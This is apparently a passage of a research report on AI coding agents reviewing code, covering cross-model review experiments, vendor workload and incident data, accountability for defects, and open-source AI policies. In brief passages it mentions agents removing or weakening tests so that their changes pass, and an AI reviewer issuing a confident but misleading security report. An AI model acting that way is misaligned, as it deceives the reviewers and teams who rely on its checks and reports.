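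*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey.

A reviewer with the same training as the author may repeat the author's misunderstandings. If the model that wrote the shop's refund function took "within 30 days" to exclude the 30th day, a second copy may read the phrase the same way and find nothing wrong with the code or the test that matches it. *The End of Code Review* argues for replacing human reviewers, but accepts that a model family may miss the kinds of security hole it tends to write. The paper recommends using several reviewing agents, possibly with different models.

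Even a modest overlap would matter. Suppose five of the 17 defects come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares. If it misses all five and finds 71.9% of the other 12, 8.4 defects escape instead of 4.8, about as many as with human review alone.

Experiments so far show less of this effect than the argument suggests. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, without running them, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests determined which programs were right:

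| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs | Faulty programs repaired | Working programs broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| **GPT-5.5** | Claude | 33 | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| **Claude** | Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| **Claude** | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own faulty programs, so it could recognize many of its own mistakes. Claude repaired five more of them, but Claude was also the better programmer, and its skill could explain the difference as easily as its different training. When Claude wrote the code, GPT-5.5 repaired no more of the faulty programs than Claude did and broke many more of the working ones. Ten faulty programs are too few to conclude much about Claude's blind spots, but the results show that a second model can do harm if it is allowed to rewrite the code.

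One advantage of the test is that the models made these mistakes naturally. However, the reviewers may have fixed some programs by solving the problem from scratch, which is harder to do with a change to a large project. Contest problems also state their requirements in full, leaving little room for the kind of misreading in the refund example.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested overlap more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. Two reviews by new sessions of the same model together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from mixing models.

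The two models also missed some of the same errors. In the pair of reviews that found 85 errors, one found 56 and the other 64. If their misses were independent, they would have found about 96 together. On the ten pieces of code, which matter most for this report, Claude reviewing its own work had the best combined score for recall and precision, so using a different model showed no advantage there.

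Song's study is small, and software matched the findings to the errors without anyone checking the matches by hand. Claude also planted the errors, and a model can recognise an error it planted more easily than one that comes from its own misunderstanding. The test could therefore have missed the blind spots that would worry a software team.

CriticGPT also found many bugs in code from a closely related model, ChatGPT, which started from the same trained model. But people had planted some of those bugs and other people had already noticed the rest, so the test would not have included a mistake that looks right to both the model and the human checker.

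Evidence is also divided on whether mixing reviewers helps. In the CRBugBench experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs by itself. Pooling three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, and pooling reviews by three different models did no better, at 59.8%. Both approaches cost more than three times as much.

GitHub, by contrast, found that mixing models helps. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news article, reports that it raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% on a budget of $3. The test apparently used GitHub's own benchmark, which *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes as a set of representative pull requests. The top tier of Copilot's review service now uses eight AI reviewers on each change, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026). GitHub sells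 the service, but its result and CRBugBench's could both be right, because the benefit depends on which models a team combines and how good each one is.

A different model is therefore worth trying as a reviewer if it is about as capable as the model that wrote the code. But it may not help with an ambiguous request, because two models with different training can both take "within 30 days" to mean fewer than 30. Someone who knows the shop's policy can prevent that mistake by writing the test for the 30th day before the agent starts.

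## What do company data show about workload, speed and failures?

The estimates so far are for defects that escape per 100 changes. The total number that reach users also depends on how many changes a team makes, which coding agents can sharply increase. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic said in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

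Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from reporting a large figure, and a 45-fold increase in code doesn't mean an equal increase in useful software. But somebody has to check the code, or decide not to, before anyone knows how useful it is.

### When a reviewer's hours are fixed

Suppose the engineers at a company each wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and spent an hour a day reading a colleague's 100 lines, or 36 seconds per line. If everyone's output grows 45-fold, each engineer has 4,500 lines a day to review, which would take 45 hours at the old pace. Reviewing them all in one hour would leave 0.8 seconds per line. Even an engineer who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing could read just 18% of the lines at the old pace.

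Agents free up some time for reviewing, but less than one might expect. DX (2026) cites Microsoft research in which engineers spent only about 14% of their time writing code. An engineer who stopped writing code altogether would gain about 67 minutes in an eight-hour day. Adding all of that to the hour of review would let them read a little over twice as much code as before. In practice they would gain less, because engineers who use AI also spend time writing instructions and checking the output, as DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* describes. (DORA is Google Cloud's research programme on how teams deliver software.)

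The number of defects also grows with the volume of changes. In the earlier example, human reviewers missed five of the ten defects in 100 human-written changes. At the same defect density, 4,500 changes would contain 450 defects, and reviewers would miss 225 of them even if they read every change as carefully as before. To miss only five, they would have to catch 98.9% of the defects.

Most companies are not in Anthropic's position. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found that as teams went from low to high AI use, each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests and the average pull request grew by 51.3%, which suggests about 76% more changed lines per developer. Developers could just about review that much at the old pace if they used most of the time they saved on writing code, but they could not review 45 times as much code however they rearranged their working day.

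### Who collected the figures

Much of the data on whole teams comes from companies that sell products to those teams. Besides Faros, the main sources are LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report*, CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* and DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*.

| Collector | Data | What the collector sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Faros** | About two years of records from 22,000 developers, up to March 2026 | A platform for analysing engineering data |
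| **LinearB** | 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams, 2025 | Engineering analytics and AI code review |
| **CircleCI** | 28.7 million automatic build and test runs, September 2025 | Build and test automation |
| **DORA** | Survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 2025 | Google Cloud, which runs DORA, sells AI and cloud services |

All four datasets can show that AI use and some outcome rose together, but not that one caused the other. LinearB comes closest to the comparison in this report because it separates pull requests by agents from those by people. CircleCI's data cover every run but don't identify which code AI wrote.

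Faros's data mix the two arrangements. Agents opened less than 1% of the pull requests, so the data mostly describe people who write code with AI help and submit it themselves. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from zero to 25%. Any increase in failures could be due to the AI-written code, the AI reviews or something else.

### Larger changes and longer waits

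LinearB divides pull requests into those that an agent created, those that a person wrote with substantial AI help, and those that a person wrote without it. The last three rows of this table give the value that three quarters of the pull requests stayed under:

| | Agent | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed lines, median** | 89 | 96 | 26 |
| **Changed lines, three quarters under** | 293 | 408 | 157 |
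| **Wait before review, three quarters under** | 17.6 hours | 8.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| **Time in review, three quarters under** | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.2 hours |

The widely advertised figure that agents' pull requests wait 5.3 times as long as unassisted ones comes from these waiting times. LinearB (2026) also claims on its website that AI pull requests wait 4.6 times as long but are reviewed twice as fast once someone picks them up. The report's figures don't support the claim that review is twice as fast. Reviews of agents' pull requests took about 50% longer than reviews of unassisted ones, and reviews of AI-assisted ones took 23% less time.

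LinearB suggests several reasons for the long waits. Agents' changes are larger, teams often give agents low-priority jobs, and nobody may feel responsible for getting the result merged. A human author who wants to finish a task will remind colleagues to review it. To find out how much each reason matters, LinearB would have to compare changes of similar size and importance within the same team.

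The merge rates fit the explanation about ownership. Teams merged 32.7% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of the others. In Watanabe and colleagues' open-source study, projects merged 83.8% of the pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code and submitted themselves, and those developers presumably wanted the changes merged. But LinearB also found large differences between agents. Devin's merge rate rose towards the human rate from April 2025, while Copilot's fell from May, so some of the gap may be due to code quality.

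*We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a small comparison by the software company Lunar Logic, describes two similar projects with some of the same engineers. In the first, developers wrote the code with little more than autocomplete, and in the second, Claude wrote all of it. The average pull request grew from 232 to 817 lines. The share of very small pull requests, which are the easiest to review, fell from one in five to one in twenty, and the share of large ones rose from 13% to 33%.

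The claim in the full title, "Now We Catch Fewer Bugs", rests on an older study at Cisco, in which reviewers reported the most defects per line in changes of under 200 lines. Lunar Logic did not count bugs. Reviewers probably do tire of long changes, but long changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for instance when they are mostly routine edits. Some of the missing one-line changes may also have ended up in larger pull requests, which would raise the average size without adding any code.

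LinearB found that AI-assisted commits touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 7.5 for unassisted ones. Reviewers who read a long AI-assisted pull request one commit at a time may therefore find it more orderly than its size suggests.

In Faros's data, the median wait for a first review rose by 157% as teams went from low to high AI use, and the median time in review became more than five times as long. Review comments increased by 25%, but Faros didn't separate AI reviewers' comments from people's, so the increase doesn't show that people were reading more carefully.

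Developers mostly report the same pattern. Sonar (2026), which sells code checkers, surveyed over 1,100 developers and described a "verification bottleneck". Teams in a JetBrains study also reported pressure on reviews, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026). In Atlassian's annual survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (InfoQ, 2026). Extra checking could explain part of that fall, as could developers forgetting how long the work used to take.

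Agents don't always slow reviews down. Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* (2026), from another company that measures software teams, followed teams that had worked with agents for six months. Their reviews sped up, and the time from starting a change to finishing it fell by 16%. The time from an idea to something customers could use fell by only 4%, because work was still waiting elsewhere. Faster review is an improvement only if reviewers still catch as many defects, which these times don't measure.

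### Does more work reach the main code?

CircleCI runs a team's tests whenever a programmer or agent saves new work to the project. Programmers usually develop a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge it into the main branch. In September 2025, the median team had 15% more runs on feature branches than a year earlier, but 7% fewer on the main branch. Among the top 5% of teams, runs rose by 85% on feature branches and 26% on the main branch.

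CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) concludes that most teams are writing more code and shipping less of it. *More code, less delivery*, a blog post about the report, argues that a test run is not a release or a finished feature. Runs on feature branches are an especially poor measure of output, because an agent that saves its work after every small step, or needs four attempts to pass the tests, sets off several runs for a single change. In the report, the median team had 3.9 feature-branch runs for every run on the main branch, while the 20 busiest organisations had 1.3.

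CircleCI probably ranked teams separately for each measure, so "the top 5%" refers to different teams each time. The reported increases are 97% for total runs, 85% for runs on one kind of branch and 26% for runs on the other, which is impossible for a single group because the total can't rise by more than both of its parts. The figures therefore can't show that the same teams are both writing and merging much more.

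The fall on the main branch has since stopped, and the tests there have been passing more often:

| | September 2025 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median runs on the main branch** | Down 7% in a year | Unchanged in a year | Unchanged since March |
| **Share of main-branch runs that passed** | 70.8% | 76.7% | Recovered further from its low |

The August results come from *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an issue of CircleCI's own newsletter. It also reports that teams now run more checks each time and repair a broken main branch sooner. In early 2026, CircleCI had blamed AI-written code for the low pass rate. If AI was the cause, teams or their tools have adapted within months. A failed run means the tests caught a defect before release, so a low pass rate doesn't mean users saw more failures.

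The newsletter uses a formula from queueing theory, Little's law, to explain why teams can start more work without finishing it any sooner:

average time to finish a change = changes in progress ÷ changes finished per week

If a team has 20 changes in progress and finishes ten a week, each change takes two weeks on average. If agents let the team work on 40 at once but it still finishes ten a week, each change takes four weeks. This calculation, known as Little's law, assumes that the number of changes in progress is steady. If agents open 12 pull requests a week and reviewers can handle only ten, the queue grows by two every week until people review faster, agents open fewer or the team merges some changes without review.

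Faros found that as teams went from low to high AI use, pull requests merged without any review, human or AI, rose by 31.3%. This figure could refer to the number of such merges or their share of all merges. If it is the number, the share rose by only about 13%, because developers were also merging 16.2% more pull requests. Faros also doesn't give the starting level. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share of agents' merges without human review fell over time, so companies and open-source projects may be moving in opposite directions.

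### Failures after release

DORA found that AI use is associated with instability, its term for releases that fail or need urgent repairs. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that if two people have the same traits, working environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability, but also better code and faster delivery. This combination is possible if people judge the code in front of them, while failures come from how many changes they release and how those changes interact.

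According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on return on investment, DORA's model assumes that the share of releases that fail rises from 5% to 6% once a team adopts AI. If the team also doubles its releases from 100 to 200 a month, its failures rise from five to 12 a month. Failure rates already differ between organisations by far more than one percentage point. In LinearB's data, fewer than 1% of releases fail at the best tenth of organisations and more than 17% at the worst two fifths.

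DORA expects productivity to dip for the first one to three months after a team adopts AI, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). A study that measured teams only during those months would make AI look worse than one that measured them a year after adoption.

The most alarming numbers come from Faros, which reports that as AI use rose, bugs per developer went up by 54% and monthly incidents (failures in live systems) by 57.9%. Incidents per merged pull request went up by 242.7%, so Faros concludes that a merged change has become more than three times as likely to cause an incident.

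Those figures are hard to reconcile. If a team used to merge 1,000 pull requests a month and have ten incidents, the reported increases would bring it to 1,162 merges and 15.8 incidents, a 36% rise in incidents per pull request. For that rate to rise by 242.7%, the team would have to merge 54% fewer pull requests than before. Faros measured merges per developer, so shrinking teams could explain some of the discrepancy, but they would have to lose more than half their developers to explain all of it.

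More likely, different teams supplied the data for different measures. Faros also calculated a percentage change for each team, which can be very large for teams that started with very few incidents. A team that goes from one incident to five has a 400% increase. The 36% is only a rough estimate, but Faros doesn't give enough support for the claim that the risk has tripled.

The bug figures are more consistent. If bugs per developer rose by 54% and merges by 16.2%, bugs per pull request should have risen by about 33%, which is close to the 28.7% Faros reports. But pull requests also became 51.3% larger, which implies that bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros says it will examine the effect of size in future editions. Users still face more bugs in total, but this may be because teams are changing more code rather than because the code is worse.

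Faros's method could exaggerate the effect of AI in several ways. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest. AI use has grown over time, so the high-use quarters usually came later, when the product may have had more users and the company may have recorded incidents more thoroughly. Faros had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. It also published only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so readers can't see which outcomes had no such link.

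DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices help. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) write that AI amplifies what a team is already like, so strong teams gain and struggling ones get worse. Faros found the same decline in strong teams as in the rest, and argues that DORA missed it in its survey because developers feel productive long before they notice the damage. Faros may be right, but it sells the kind of measurement it recommends in place of surveys.

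These figures are also sometimes credited to the wrong source. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* attributes to DORA a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both match Faros's results so closely that they almost certainly come from the same data, so they don't confirm Faros's findings. Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* shows that another popular figure, a 98% increase in merged pull requests among developers with AI, is also Faros's own. Faros's 2026 study, which used a different and larger set of teams, found an increase of only 16.2%. A company that planned its review staffing around the 98% figure would have prepared for six times as much extra work as one that used the 16.2% figure.

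None of these reports traces individual incidents to the code changes that caused them. To compare the two arrangements, a company would have to record whether a human or an AI wrote each of those changes, which of them reviewed it, and whether the reviewer could have spotted the fault.

### The causes that practitioners propose

To investigate what might connect AI use to these outcomes, Agarwal and colleagues randomly sampled 3,100 Reddit threads and articles, such as engineering blog posts, from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the passages about code review, and the researchers used the labels to build a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links.

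Agarwal and colleagues start from the volume of code. A team can respond by reading each change less closely or by reviewing for more of the day. Many practitioners find reviewing more tiring than writing code, so longer hours of review can reduce their motivation and lead them to read less closely anyway. AI-written code adds to the problem because it looks polished and has no author who can explain it. Reviewers who distrust the code read it more closely, but that takes longer and adds to the queue.

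The practitioners also describe a feedback loop in which a reviewer who skims a change doesn't learn how that part of the program works, and so has more trouble reviewing the next change to it. If they are right, a team could keep up with its review queue for months while becoming worse at finding defects.

Some of the company data fit this account. In LinearB's data, AI-assisted changes were much larger than unassisted ones but spent less time in review. Reviewers may have been skimming, or AI reviewers may have already dealt with the simple problems. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers approved more of the agents' changes and commented less over time. This is compatible with fewer changes now going entirely without human review, because a reviewer can approve a change after only a quick glance.

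Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that the diagram is a set of hypotheses. Some of the documents are advertising, and language models may have written others. A company could test the first link by randomly limiting how many agent-written pull requests some reviewers receive each day, planting known defects, and comparing how many each group finds.

### Deciding which changes a person reads

Practitioners disagree about whether stricter rules slow a team down, and Agarwal and colleagues think it depends on which changes the rules cover. Requiring human approval for every change lengthens the queue, but requiring it only for risky changes can shorten the queue because the rest no longer wait for a person.

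Faros recommends a rule of the second kind. People would review changes to security, critical systems and anything customers use directly. An AI reviewer could approve lower-risk changes, but nothing would merge without some review. A person would therefore have to read the refund function, even though it is small. Faros advises against relying only on more reviewers and stricter checks to handle the extra code. It would rather have agents test their work against the team's standards before submitting it.

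GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* gives human reviewers a ten-minute routine. An AI reviewer goes first. The person then checks whether the agent has removed or weakened any tests, searches for existing code that does the same job as the new functions, and follows the most important logic from input to output, including its boundary cases. This last step could expose the mistake about the 30th day. At ten minutes each, a person can review six pull requests in an hour a day. GitHub also tells reviewers to send back changes whose purpose they can't describe in one sentence. It doesn't suggest using agents less, which may be because it sells both the agents and the AI reviewer.

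Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests over several years, the vast majority with no person involved. They do jobs such as updating the outside software that Spotify's programs depend on. Spotify began automating this work before coding agents, when its code was growing seven times faster than its number of engineers. Spotify doesn't say in that account how many of these changes caused failures.

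Dropping human review is easier to justify for routine maintenance, because a program can make much the same edit in thousands of places and the existing tests can show whether everything still works. Spotify has since connected a coding agent called Honk to the same system, according to Anthropic's *Coding is no longer the constraint* (2026). An agent can make a different choice in each place, so the older automation's record is weaker evidence of how safe the agent's changes are.

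InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI had helped Spotify more than double the number of changes it merged each month. In response, Spotify reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its ability to undo a release. Monitoring and quick reversal limit the damage from defects that get past review, if somebody notices the failure. They work well when a release crashes a service. If a release made a shop's software wrongly refuse refunds on the 30th day, nothing would crash, and the shop might learn of the mistake only when customers complained.

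## Who is responsible when a defect gets through?

Suppose the refund function has been in use for three months when customers start to complain. The shop has refused 40 refunds of £60 each for orders returned on the 30th day. Someone now has to explain and correct the error, someone may get the blame, and someone has to pay the £2,400, but these need not be the same person.

### One refund error in both arrangements

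In the first arrangement, a programmer wrote `days < 30`, an AI reviewer checked the function and a colleague approved it. The programmer can explain the line, perhaps by admitting that she misread the policy. If the AI reviewer warned her about the 30th day, the record shows that she dismissed the warning. She is still responsible for the line if the reviewer missed the error. The colleague who approved it shares some of the responsibility. But if the team lets an AI reviewer's approval replace the colleague's, the programmer is the only person who has agreed to the change.

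In the example where a human reviewed AI-written code, the agent picked one interpretation of a developer's request and wrote a test that repeated its mistake. A colleague saw the test pass and approved the change. The developer can explain the request and the colleague can explain the approval, but neither of them chose the comparison on line 9. Their employer decided how many changes the colleague had to review that day. The company that developed the agent trained a model that produced a guess instead of a clarifying question. Each of them contributed to the error and can blame somebody else for it.

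| | A person writes, software checks | An agent writes, a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the wrong comparison?** | The programmer | The agent |
| **Who can explain the choice?** | The programmer | Possibly nobody |
| **Who could have stopped it?** | The programmer and any human approver | The developer who made the request and the approver |
| **Who decided how much time there was for review?** | The employer | The employer |
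| **Who owes the customers their refunds?** | The shop | The shop |

The last row is the same in both columns because the customers' contract is with the shop. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's mistake. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, but a shop that blamed its coding agent would probably be held liable too.

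Responsibility can also become unclear when an AI reviews human-written code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes an AI reviewer that produces a confident but misleading security report, which a developer then approves without checking, and calls the difficulty of assigning liability afterwards a "problem of many hands". In the refund example, an AI reviewer might report that it had checked the date limits and found them correct. The colleague who relied on that report would still be answerable for the approval, but would have a better excuse than one who never looked. Dorner and colleagues argue more generally that people remain formally accountable when tools do part of the judging, but that it becomes less clear whose judgement decided the matter.

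### How peer review shares responsibility

How responsible programmers feel for a change can vary. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The engineers mentioned their own standards, professional integrity, pride in their work and their reputation. The researchers then ran four focus groups of five or six engineers. Each group spent about an hour reviewing code together and another hour working with a language model's review.

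When people reviewed the code, responsibility spread from the author to the group. Authors became less protective of their work, and reviewers began to treat its faults as partly their own. One participant said of approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

This stopped when the language model did the reviewing. Another participant said, "I'll be the only person responsible". Engineers also took the model's suggestions less seriously because, as one participant put it, "you cannot hold the model accountable". A colleague who approves a bad change risks some of their reputation, whereas a model has nothing at stake. The researchers also name the loss of human interaction, the loss of recognition from peers, and distrust of the technology.

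Alami, Jensen and Ernst measured how accountable people said they felt, not how many defects they let through. An author who knows that nobody shares the blame might check more carefully. The AI session came second in every group, so tiredness or the contrast with the first hour could have affected the answers. The model also replaced the human reviewers, whereas many teams use an AI reviewer alongside a colleague, whose approval can still spread responsibility in the usual way.

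In a related study, *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) had 20 engineers review each other's code and respond to a review by ChatGPT. The engineers found the model's criticism emotionally easier to take, but its long and sometimes poorly targeted comments took more mental effort to work through. The two findings may have the same cause. If programmers are careful partly to protect their reputation, a reviewer that can't embarrass them is more comfortable but gives them less reason to be careful.

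When an agent writes the code, the author has nothing at stake. No known study has repeated the focus groups with an agent as the author, but Rahman and colleagues found a similar concern in a survey of 239 practitioners. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents when the change was AI-written, compared with 14.6% when it was human-written. Respondents selected these reasons in a questionnaire, so the figures don't show that reviews of agents' work actually pause twice as often. The difference still makes sense, because a reviewer who doubts a colleague's change can ask the colleague about it and knows who will fix it if it breaks something later.

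### Who does the work of making a change reviewable?

Some reviewers now ask about ownership before they read the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which uses the same survey, reports what respondents require of AI-written changes before reviewing them in detail. The most common requirements were passing tests (66.5%) and a clear description (56.9%). Evidence that a known human would maintain the code mattered to 41.8%, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code.

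Respondents said how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of code change, from a person and from an AI, without asking for more explanation if the code had passed its tests. The gap between the two was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. On those terms, 52.3% would probably accept a person's refactoring, but only 19.7% would probably accept an AI's. Few would accept security-sensitive code from either a person (8.4%) or an AI (5.4%). The questions about AI always came second and put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation, so the true effect of authorship is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

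A change can look complete even though nobody has worked out its purpose, limited its scope, tested it properly or agreed to maintain it. The paper calls this unfinished work "reviewability debt". The reviewer then has to do the work or send the change back. One respondent called it unfair and unsustainable when a change "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

This affects how fairly reviewers think they should treat the person behind a change. Of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about differences in effort, 57.0% said they put more effort into a review when the contributor had visibly worked on the change. 45.3% described a colder, more audit-like review for code that seemed to come straight from a prompt. About one in six said the tool shouldn't matter.

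Stricter treatment could hurt a newcomer who used AI carefully, because good code no longer proves that its author understood it. When respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and might never return, 55.6% would first ask them to show that they understood the code, and only 12.6% would close changes that looked like unmodified AI output. A professional response to the first round of feedback impressed 82.4% of respondents, while an active GitHub profile impressed 23.4%. Stricter treatment can therefore be reasonably fair if it depends on something the newcomer can do during the review.

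Projects may be harsher in practice than the survey answers suggest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that AI-written contributions had reduced the merge rate for one-time contributors by about 18%. Survey respondents also have a reason to sound welcoming.

### Blame without control

One weakness of asking for a human owner is that the person who approved the code may have had little chance of finding the defect. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

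One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. The operators acted on that information, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

A reviewer of agents' code can end up in the same position. In the earlier example of a 45-fold increase in code, reviewers with an hour a day had 0.8 seconds per line. If one of them approved the refund function, investigators would find their name on the approval, but might not find the decision to give them 4,500 lines to read, because nobody records that in the pull request. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes that human reviewers make the final decision to merge, so that responsibility stays clear. If those reviewers don't have enough time and information, the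 proposal would create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

The argument for holding submitters responsible is that standards fall when nobody has to answer for a change. If an agent's user can submit code unread and take no responsibility when it fails, the easiest course is to submit a lot of it. Someone who expects to be questioned about the code has a reason to read it before submitting it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) studied how open-source projects use this idea and describes accountability as "answerability and ownership in review, not blame". The submitter has to understand the change, explain it and remain available to revise it. One project in the study, CloudNativePG, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer.

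That reply is convincing when applied to the person who submits a change, but much less so for the person who approves it. The submitter decides what to ask the agent for, whether to read the result and whether to send it. If they don't have time to check ten changes, they can submit two. An approver at a company usually controls none of this and can only accept or refuse what arrives. Refusing may also count against them if a manager is tracking how many changes the team merges.

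A company can name an approver and still avoid Elish's problem if that person can send a change back without being penalized, has a queue short enough to read, and knows what the software is supposed to do. The last condition may matter most in the refund example, since nobody can spot the error without knowing the returns policy. Some respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposed sending risky changes to someone who knows the area, which would help. But no known study has tested whether naming an owner, with or without these conditions, reduces defects.

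Naming somebody also requires accurate records, which a company loses if its agents act through people's accounts.

### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so many have written their rules down. They mostly put responsibility on the human who submits the change.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the human who submits AI-generated code fully responsible for it. Kernel contributors already add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. Only humans can legally certify this, so AI agents must not add the line. The human must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing rules, and sign it.

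The kernel's rules also cover AI assistants that look for bugs. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant should try to reproduce the fault before reporting it. It then has to write and test a fix, and state clearly what it couldn't test. It must never send anything itself. The maintainers complain that they waste too much time on unverified reports, and these steps move the work of checking back to the person using the tool.

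LLVM, a project that makes compilers and related tools, describes the contributor as "always the author" and fully accountable. Contributors must read all AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. The project's policy bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval. It also bans AI reviewers that publish comments nobody has checked, so it covers both arrangements compared here. An AI reviewer is acceptable if people choose to use it and a human stays involved. The one standing exception is a bot that maintains some of the project's build files.

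LLVM justifies its policy on the grounds that a change should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. AI output that the contributor hasn't read fails that test because it leaves maintainers to do the contributor's design and checking. The policy also bars contributors from using AI on issues marked as good for beginners, since the project keeps those for people to learn from.

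The *Code of Conduct* for Zig, a programming language, bans all AI-generated code and text. The ban on text includes paraphrasing a model's output and using a model to translate or correct spelling. Zig's maintainers review newcomers' first contributions in the hope that the newcomers will become trusted colleagues, and they see no such benefit in reviewing a model's output.

Bans like Zig's are in the minority. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, most of them from GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects:

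| | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| **Permit or encourage AI in code** | 83.3% |
| **Forbid AI in code** | 14.9% |
| **Require a high level of human involvement** | 67.3% |
| **Require contributors to disclose AI use** | 48.8% |
| **Hold the human contributor accountable** | 43.4% |

The other 56.6% of policies don't mention accountability, but none exempts contributors from it. One unusually relaxed project tells contributors that they needn't fully understand every line an agent writes. The researchers found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects, about 12%, so most projects have no visible AI rules. Of 92 separate policy files that the researchers tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and about half had already been revised.

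*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined the reasons behind the rules of 209 projects. Of the 42 that prohibited AI, 34 cited the burden on maintainers, 33 the quality of the code and 24 copyright or licensing. All 34 projects that allowed AI under conditions wanted contributors to understand what they submitted. A fifth of the projects banned AI, a larger share than in the other survey, but half of the study's sources came from a list that included many projects hostile to AI, so its figures are better evidence of why projects adopt rules than of how common each rule is.

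Some projects that accept AI-written code refuse AI-written bug reports. Tests can expose faulty code, but somebody has to spend time trying to reproduce a reported bug before they can tell that it doesn't exist. At least five projects let trusted maintainers ignore the restrictions on AI, which fits the idea that the rules are more about whom the project can rely on than about the tool.

A project can hold contributors responsible for AI-written code without asking them to name the model they used. The kernel used to ask for the model's name. Hora and colleagues report that it dropped this request to avoid giving software companies free advertising, but it still holds the human fully responsible. The Python library Requests goes further and tells contributors to remove any label naming a model as co-author and take ownership of every line. Other projects have moved towards more labelling.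 *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) describes how the Apache Software Foundation recommended a "Generated-by" label in 2023, which OpenInfra, another foundation, later adopted and made compulsory.

That paper links the labels to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, on transparency. The link is loose, since Article 13 covers the information that providers of high-risk AI systems give to organisations using them, and doesn't require programmers to label their changes.

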